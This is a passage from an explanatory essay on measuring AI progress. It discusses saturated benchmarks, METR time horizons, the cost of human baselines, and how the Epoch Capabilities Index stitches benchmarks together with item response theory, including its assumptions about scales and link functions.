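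*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduces another set of unsolved problems, with stricter conditions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that he considered both important and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

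In log-odds, Astra scored 3.7 on Tier 4 and −3.5 on the Erdős problems. It is near the ceiling of one test and near the floor of the next, as GPT-4 was with GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME in 2023. Part of the gap comes from the rule that proofs must be written in Lean. Translating a proof can be a huge job in itself, and an 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Budget also matters, since Astra solved three more of the problems in further attempts with more money. Each successful attempt cost between $363 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

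The First Proof project tests models in the range between these two. Each batch has ten new research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and experts grade the proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven out of ten for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Using new problems stops models from learning the answers in advance, but it makes trends harder to interpret. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, and some of that improvement could come from easier problems. At least one AI system solved each problem in the October batch, so this test also has little room left to measure further progress.

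### Longer tasks for time horizons

In January 2026, METR enlarged its time-horizon suite to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Recent progress looked faster on the new suite, so a change in the measured trend can come from the tasks as well as the models.

The extra tasks delayed saturation only briefly. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the suite. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimated time horizon from the initial 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

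On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. The interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR was right to report the estimate as "at least" 16 hours, but a forecaster who plots it at exactly 16 hours will underestimate the trend if the true horizon is much longer.

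Cotra warned in March that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create enough long software tasks to measure models through the end of the year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on new, harder tasks. METR had timed people on most of the earlier tasks, but most of the task lengths in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal reports. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones. The figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models therefore reflects both the models' measured performance and a judgement about how long people would take.

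A consistent bias in these estimates would be hard to detect, because researchers can check them only against tasks that people have finished, and those are mostly short. Someone who estimates two-hour tasks well may still be badly wrong about a two-week project.

The time humans need for a task may also predict AI success less well when tasks are longer. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots of how well human time predicts success, especially when a suite adds longer tasks.

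The November update also includes open-ended tasks that a computer can't mark. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models have plenty of room to improve on such tasks, but METR can't place the tasks on the horizon chart without a rule for what counts as success.

### What a long baseline costs

METR could replace estimates with measurements by paying people to do the tasks. If two people each do 50 tasks of 32 hours, that takes 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist time, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, which gives the following minimum costs:

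| Task length | Hours for 50 tasks, two people each | Pay at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 800 | $40,000 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | $800,000 |

The real cost would be much higher. Many specialists charge more than $50 an hour, and METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. If half the attempts fail, getting two successes per task takes about four attempts, and the 32-hour tasks could need up to 6,400 hours. Someone also has to write and test the tasks. The whole set could easily cost more than $1 million.

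Recruitment and time are obstacles as well as money. A 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to do that, since many would have to leave their jobs. Hiring more people at once can shorten the wait for the whole set, but each 160-hour task still takes four weeks.

Lee expected tasks of up to 160 hours to keep the benchmark useful for at least a couple more years. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in about nine months. Each further doubling of task length doubles the cost of timing people and keeps the suite useful for another 3.6 months. METR can probably afford one or two more doublings, but it won't keep up with that trend for long by paying for human baselines.

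### Using the tasks that models already solve

Another approach, which takes less work, is to get more information from old tests. Two models may both solve a problem, but one might reach the answer directly while the other makes several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder problems.

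The researchers simulated saturation using past results. They grouped models by half-year of release and counted a problem as saturated if the three strongest models from one half-year all solved it. For each model from the next half-year, the prediction methods received only transcripts of the saturated problems that model had solved. A transcript is the full record of how a model worked, including its reasoning and tool use. The researchers then compared the predictions with capabilities they calculated from the harder problems using item response theory.

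In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. Across 16 models, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, which is 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units of capability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. Judging transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as their length, did not clearly beat the baseline.

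The 5.3-fold improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is very weak. Every new model is assigned the average capability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to assuming no progress. A fairer baseline would extend the recent trend, as forecasters normally do.

The method also depends on seeing the model's reasoning. When the researchers hid it, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. The study mainly used open-weight models because many companies don't release their models' full reasoning. Outside testers would find it harder to apply the method to the strongest closed models.

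For forecasting, the biggest weakness of pairwise judging is that it can fail when the type of model changes. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the weak baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems in a new way. Testers can discover such a failure only by giving the new models harder problems, so pairwise judging can extend the life of an old benchmark but still needs new tasks to check its results.

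## Joining many benchmarks into one index

A saturated benchmark still provides useful information about the weaker models tested on it earlier. If some of those models were also tested on a harder benchmark, their results show how much harder it is, and researchers can place both benchmarks on one scale. Doing this for dozens of benchmarks, which researchers call stitching, produces a scale that covers a much wider range of capability than any single benchmark.

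Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and connected them with the logistic formula from item response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The fit ignores release dates and computing power, so if capability rises steadily over time, that pattern comes from the scores.

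### A worked example

Suppose three models have taken two tests, but only model B has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – | 1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 5 |

For simplicity, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. A's 73% on the easy test is 1 in log-odds and B's 88% is 2, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. B's 12% on the hard test is −2 in log-odds, so that test's difficulty is two units above B's capability, at 4. C scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 5.

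A and C have the same score but never took the same test, and the fit places C four units ahead. It also predicts that A would score about 5% on the hard test and C about 99% on the easy one, although nobody has measured either result.

The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard test and raised its score from 12% to 27%, the test's estimated difficulty would drop to 3. C's estimated capability would then drop from 5 to 4, even though its answers were the same. With more models linking the two tests, one unusual model would have less effect on the estimates.

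The example also assumed the slopes, and one linking model is too few to check them. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 3 and C's capability would be 3.5, and all four scores would fit just as well. A second linking model could show which slope is right, but a weak one would help little. A, for example, would score 5% on the hard test with the original slope and 2% with a slope of 2, a small difference to detect.

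The zero point is still a convention, and so is the unit, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes gives the same predicted scores. Researchers therefore have to choose both, as the Celsius scale traditionally does by assigning 0 and 100 degrees to the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

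### The data behind the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. A typical model had around seven scores. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would be poorly linked to the rest.

Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent methods, and others from outside sources that often use different scaffolds for different models. Developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the best closed models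 than they are.

Saturated benchmarks stay in the data even though they barely distinguish one current model from another. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, old benchmarks such as GSM8K, MMLU and WinoGrande extend the scale back to earlier models, so current models can be compared with them.

On the WinoGrande scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. These numbers mean little by themselves, so the paper suggests measuring progress in jumps that people remember, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half such a jump above GPT-4. This helps compare past models, but it's hard to picture what a model two jumps above GPT-5 could do.

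### The ECI since November 2026

Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, the ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks by its own count. It leaves out Elo-style ratings because the formula needs scores between 0% and 100%. The ECI fixes its zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, instead of using one benchmark.

In November 2026, Epoch AI began fitting the index with a Bayesian model, as Barry (2026) reports in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method starts with a wide range of possible values and works out how plausible each combination is, given the benchmark scores. This gives each AI model a distribution of possible capabilities. Epoch AI publishes the distribution's average and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value.

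The distributions also allow direct comparisons between models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on its release that month, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra came out soon afterwards, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it and Claude Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the index.

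The record score is now further from GPT-5's than GPT-5's is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so it is sensitive to the estimates for these two anchor models. Suppose new results lowered Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5 by two points. GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but the rest of the scale would stretch, raising Claude Fable 5.2 from 174 to about 179. Epoch AI rescales each plausible set of values separately, so the published ranges for other models include this uncertainty, while the two anchors appear to have none.

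Scores also change when new models and results enter the data. An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra a score of 166, three points below its November score. A forecast that a model will reach 180 by a certain date should therefore specify which version of the index counts.

### Slope and noise

A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

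| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, frontier models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but less than a year on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar strength, but only until it saturates.

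Real scores scatter around the expected ones, and the new method estimates how much they do so on each benchmark. It assumes that the scatter is largest in the middle and shrinks towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(p(1−p))

Here p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's standard deviation when p is 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the scatter falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. But the curve is so flat there that the score measures capability less precisely. With that σ, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI gives a model's capability to within about two ECI points either way, and a score of 95% to within about four. On WeirdML the margins are 5 and 11 points.

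These margins depend on the assumption that noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the simpler assumption that noise is the same at every score. On that assumption, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 locates a model to within 0.75 ECI points, but a score of 95% only to within 4. Epoch AI's formula would give a margin of about 1.7 at 95%. That formula is right for sampling error, which shrinks near 100%. But errors in the answer key don't shrink, and they account for a larger share of the score differences between models near the top. The 1.7-point margin is therefore probably too small for a test with many faulty questions.

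### What to do with a perfect score

The new method uses a beta distribution, a probability distribution that cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore clips the scores, replacing any above 99.9% with 99.9% and any below 0.1% with 0.1%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the results.

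A calculation with one perfect score shows why it can. The table gives the capability that best explains that score, in ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, again with a σ of 10 percentage points.

| A perfect score counts as | Slope 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | Slope 0.08, as on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 17 points | 45 points |
| 99.9% | 21 points | 55 points |
| 99.99% | 23 points | 61 points |

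As a score approaches 100%, each extra nine raises the capability estimate, which never converges. In the real index, a model's other scores limit the estimate. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so no model's position depends on perfect scores alone. But the index still counts a qualifying model's perfect scores, and the newest models have the most perfect scores and the fewest informative results.

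Counting a perfect result as 99.9% also overstates what a small test can show. A model with a true success rate of 95% would still solve all 41 private problems in Tier 4 about 12% of the time. Epoch AI could avoid clipping by fitting the number of tasks solved instead of the percentage. Solving 41 out of 41 would then count as weaker evidence than solving 4,100 out of 4,100. Epoch AI would need the number of tasks in every benchmark, and it would still have to allow for noise from scaffolds and specialisation.

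### Converting the index into hours

To give their scale a more familiar unit, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. They took the models that had both measurements, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of them, and tested the line on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85) and gives the following conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

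horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 hour 48 minutes | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours 1 minute | 2 hours 17 minutes |

None of these conversions is off by more than about a third, which is well within METR's margins of error. The index also predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. Six of them predicted horizons better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so luck may explain their results. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than predicting the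 average horizon for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are also mostly software.

However, a fit of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because the index and time horizons both rise over time, and almost any measure that increases from one generation of models to the next will correlate with time horizons. A harder test would be whether, among several models released in the same month, the one with the highest index score also has the longest time horizon.

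Converting ECI scores to time horizons is less reliable beyond the models used to fit the conversion. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 32 hours and Claude Fable 5.2 about 64 hours. METR's longest figure for public models in November was 27 hours. It is hard to tell from the original data whether a doubling takes four, five or six points. At four points, Claude Fable 5.2's horizon would be 146 hours, and at six, 37 hours.

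The time horizons converted from ECI scores also refer to the kind of tasks METR measures. If a model raises its ECI by improving at mathematics or visual puzzles, the formula gives it a longer horizon, even if it has made no progress on long software projects. The conversion is a reasonable way to explain an ECI score to someone who knows METR's chart, as long as METR has measured models of similar strength. It is poor evidence about week-long tasks, because neither ECI nor METR's measurements have covered them.

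### One number for many skills

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and ask how much it matters. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores explained an average of 81% of the variation in the real ones, so a single number summarizes most results well.

The errors still show a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined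 strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Two models with the same ECI can therefore be good at different things. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. If a model scores 160 on the mathematics index, its mathematics results are those expected from a model with a general ECI of 160. Jaeho Lee's comparison shows what the general score can hide:

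| Model | General | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led by two points overall but trailed by three in software. Someone forecasting the automation of programming should use the software index, although it uses fewer tests. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field to score a model there.

The assumption of a single ability fails more badly when the index includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't fit both groups, because it gives each benchmark the same difficulty for everyone.

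A 2026 extension of the index deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, and the weighted sum replaces capability in the logistic formula, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The extension predicts held-out scores much better than a single ability does.

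It needs much stronger assumptions, though. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without added assumptions, different runs of the fit produced different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, by more if more time has passed. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some of the human groups and older models differently.

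The assumption about model families is a drawback for forecasting because it builds some progress into the estimates before anyone measures a trend. The single-axis method avoids this. Four axes are useful for comparing models with people or describing a model's strengths. A single-axis index is safer for measuring a long trend, ideally with a field index beside it to show whether most of the progress comes from one skill.

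### Whole benchmarks as single questions

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, so MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter as one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the index, even though the underlying answers are the same.

Suppose a model's results imply an ECI of 150 on one benchmark and 156 on another, equally informative one. The combined estimate is 153. If the first benchmark's publisher releases it as two separate tests, the estimate becomes 152.

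Estimating the noise of each benchmark separately solves only part of this problem. If a test is split in two, each half has fewer questions, so its scores vary more from luck and the Bayesian method gives it less weight. But some of the noise comes from specialisation. A model that is unusually good at one half will be unusually good at the other, and the formula counts this as two independent pieces of evidence. The same happens when several developers publish similar programming tests.

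Ho and colleagues used overall benchmark scores because results for single questions often aren't public, and because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes some of those missing results available, with 923,158 records covering 343 models and 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks for AI agents. It uses these records to calculate capability scores, and the resulting ranking of models has a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, where 1 would mean the same order.

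The correlation of 0.84 is reassuring because the two sets of benchmarks are quite different. But it is easy to rank models roughly correctly when they range from very weak to very strong, and this correlation leaves room for many disagreements among models of similar strength. Krsteski and colleagues also cite a finding that models with identical total scores can disagree on 16% to 66% of individual questions.

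The task-level data also show a problem that total scores hide. A benchmark may check several parts of a task and count it as solved only if every check passes. Krsteski and colleagues found that this rule can give a model a score near zero even when it passes many of the checks. The ECI would assign such a benchmark an extremely high difficulty, even though part of that difficulty comes from the scoring rule.

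### Uncertainty at the top of the scale

The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place. Few models do well on them, so nearly all their scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

One low score fits many combinations of slope and difficulty. If a model scores 2% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the test's difficulty is about 19 ECI points above the model's capability. If the test is as shallow as WeirdML, the gap is about 49 points. If capability rises 14 points a year, models would reach a score of 50% in 16 months in the first case and in three and a half years in the second. The slope becomes clear only when some models score near 50%, which is too late to forecast when they will reach that score.

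This also affects the first models that do well on a new test. They get credit for beating a test that looks extremely hard. If many other models soon do well too, the fit lowers the test's estimated difficulty, and the early leaders can lose some of their points even though their own results have not changed.

The strongest models have the opposite problem, because few tests are hard enough for them. When Anthropic built its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its score had a wide margin of error. The index has no maximum, but like a time horizon, it can only measure a model if someone has written hard enough tasks.

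### Whether item response theory suits AI models

Educational testers developed item response theory for exams with hundreds or thousands of students, but AI evaluations often have far more questions than models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates of question difficulty from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large groups of people. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its score but doesn't add another independent test-taker. The paper also cites simulations in which the method became less reliable when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

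These objections apply only partly to the ECI. It treats each benchmark as a single item, so it has more test-takers than items. The new version also starts by assuming that every capability in a very wide range is equally likely, rather than assuming a bell curve. But 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks is only about 35 per benchmark, and many come from closely related models by the same developer, so each benchmark has even fewer independent test-takers.

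Item response theory also assumes that, once you know a model's capability, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. Claudiness violates this assumption, because a model that beats its predicted score on one programming test will probably beat it on the next one too. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) replies that the method tolerates moderate violations of its assumptions, and that researchers can switch to a version with several dimensions if necessary. The paper's tests outside language models are weak support, because they use artificial data generated by the same formula that the method then fits.

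*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers better support because it applied the method to real data, from 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough if each was chosen to suit the model, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. This would not work if the estimated difficulties were mostly noise. The result shows that the method can summarise answers within one kind of test, which is easier than putting mathematics, programming and puzzles on one scale.

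### AECI, MCI and other versions

Developers also build private versions of the index that include their internal tests. Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report it published with the model. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic counts the same model with and without written reasoning as two models, which adds much less independent information than two unrelated models would.

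Only a few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so the AECI has the same weakness as the example in which B was the only link between A and C. Anthropic therefore says that AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable. It estimates the index's margins of error by refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and considers the choice of benchmarks the biggest source of uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could favour or disfavour Claude Mythos Preview's strengths.

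Private tests can extend the scale upwards if they are harder than the public ones. Other developers can't train for them, but outsiders also can't check which skills dominate the index. Anthropic published its internal ECI scores only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read the values off the chart before converting them to time horizons. OpenAI has its own version, the OECI, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

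METR's index, the MCI, is part of its assessment of abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method in an appendix. Like the AECI, the MCI is fitted separately from the ECI, so an MCI value can't be read as an ECI value.

Giving all the indices the same two anchor models would align their zero points and units, but their values still wouldn't mean the same thing. Epoch AI's mathematics and software indices already share a scale with the general ECI, yet GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores differ by six points. An index built mainly from programming tests would favour different models from one built mainly from mathematics tests. If enough models appear on two indices, a forecaster can fit a conversion between them, as Ho and colleagues did with time horizons. The conversion will be least reliable for a model whose strengths differ from those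 of the models used to fit it.

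## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

Besides ranking models, forecasters often claim that progress has sped up, or that one release was a bigger step than another. These claims compare the sizes of gains, so they depend on how much capability one unit represents at different points on the scale. The choice of scale can affect whether progress looks steady or accelerating. The ECI rises roughly linearly, while time horizons grow exponentially, although both measure much the same models.

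### Order, intervals and ratios

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and failed to agree. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by classifying scales by how far you can change the numbers without losing information.

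| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Also how many times as much one thing has | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, kelvins |

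Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F. The two steps are equal on both scales, so it makes sense to say the second rise was as big as the first. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero point is a convention. The ratio of the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit is 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the rise from 10 to 20 °C is only 3.5%.

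The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but equal steps on it are not equal increases in hardness. Squaring the numbers would still leave every mineral in the right order. Suppose AI scores also give only an order, and the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Progress looks steady on this scale, but squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which looks like acceleration, and taking square roots gives 1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2, which looks like a slowdown.

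### The argument from the link function

In August 2026, a critic of both the ECI and METR's chart argued that AI research has no interval scale of capability. The argument has four steps:

1. Claims about the speed or acceleration of progress need an interval scale.
2. Test scores guarantee only the order of the models.
3. An index gets its intervals from the link function, the curve that converts test scores into positions on the scale.
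4. Researchers choose that curve, so claims about speed and acceleration rest partly on a modelling choice.

The claim that speed needs an interval scale is mostly right, with two exceptions. First, if one company takes a year to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes two, the first was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that keeps the order. Second, a sudden change in the rate of progress is fairly robust to the choice of scale. If an index rises by 5 points a year until March and by 15 points a year afterwards, a smooth change of scale stretches the trend just before and just after March by the same factor, so the rate still triples. A smooth change of scale can, however, create or remove a gradual bend. A jump can also come from an abrupt change in the scale, which is how the critic explains the acceleration that both measures showed in 2024.

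Even the order of models can depend on the mix of tests. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI but lower on the software index. However, scores from several overlapping tests contain some information about the sizes of gaps in capability, provided the tests have curves of the same shape.

The effect of the link function is easiest to see on a single benchmark. Suppose the best scores in four successive years are 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3%. The table shows each year's gain relative to the first gain, using four S-shaped link functions.

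| Link function | First gain | Second gain | Third gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 − e^(−e^x), which flattens quickly near 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| e^(−e^(−x)), which flattens slowly near 100% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The same scores can mean steady, slowing or accelerating progress, and nothing in them shows which curve is right.

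The choice of curve matters less for an index that combines many tests, because the curves differ most near 0% and 100% and nearly agree in the middle. For example, going from 50% to 65% covers 45% of the distance from 50% to 80% on the logistic curve, and 46% on the bell curve. If the index always includes a test on which the best models score about 50%, the choice makes little difference. The critic accepts that another curve would not change the broad shape of the ECI's trend.

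The critic also found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' plain ranks. This is less reassuring, because ranks contain no information about intervals yet would give nearly the same picture. Ranks are a bad measure of progress because a company that split one large upgrade into a hundred small releases would move its best model up a hundred places.

The ECI depends more heavily on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once you shift and stretch it. Real curves probably differ, for instance because some tests have a few very easy questions and a long tail of hard ones. If researchers let each test have any rising curve, the index can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

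Time horizons are much less sensitive to the link function, because their units come from human working time. The curve is used only to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two quite different curves to models' results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One was METR's logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, and the other was an exponential decay in human time itself. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of similar size.

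Tying a scale of ability to an outside quantity is an old idea in education. Fithian gives the Lexile Framework for reading as an example. Tying a scale this way defines what its numbers mean, but it doesn't settle whether a forecaster should measure gains in hours or in doublings.

### Why one chart is straight and the other explodes

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites a well-known result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord: you can put the abilities from item response theory through any transformation that keeps their order and get an equally valid model. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more optimistic, and gives such a capability score as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. Both can be right, because the intervals are fixed only for someone who insists on writing the formula in terms of differences. With a slope of 1, it has an equivalent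 form in terms of ratios, like the Bradley–Terry model's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))) = K / (K + L), where K = e^C and L = e^D

A model's capability can be written as C or as K = e^C, with the task's difficulty, D, rescaled to match. If C rises by one unit a year, K grows 2.7-fold a year. Both forms predict the same results on every task, so no test could show whether progress is really linear or exponential.

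The ECI and METR's time horizon are related in roughly this way, with the ECI as something like C and the horizon as something like K. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the horizon doubles every five ECI points, the rise from 140 to 150 adds 1 hour 43 minutes to the horizon, and the rise from 150 to 160 adds 6 hours 51 minutes. On a logarithmic axis, METR's chart becomes about as straight as the ECI's. The share of METR's tasks that models solve behaves like the ECI, rising six percentage points with about every doubling of the horizon.

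Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. The critic's best example compares two consecutive Claude models. In METR's revised figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would exceed all earlier progress combined, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the increase is 1.3, about a tenth of the 13 doublings between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

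The numbers in this example are uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. If Opus 4.6 had also solved all the short tasks, as in Barry's test, its 50% horizon would fall to nine hours and the step would shrink to about 250 minutes. But the argument works for any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would double every 3.6 months.

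That result is reasonable for some quantities. The last doubling of the world's computing power, for example, added as much as all the earlier ones combined. The result is strange only for capability in the everyday sense, because Opus 4.6 was a good upgrade to a model that could already do a great deal. The example is therefore a good reason not to treat hours as units of general ability, but it doesn't prove that doublings are the right units.

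There is also a plausible reason why steady progress would produce exponential horizons. When psychologists time people on a task, the results usually spread out by multiples, and a common model of completion times is:

time = e^(difficulty − ability)

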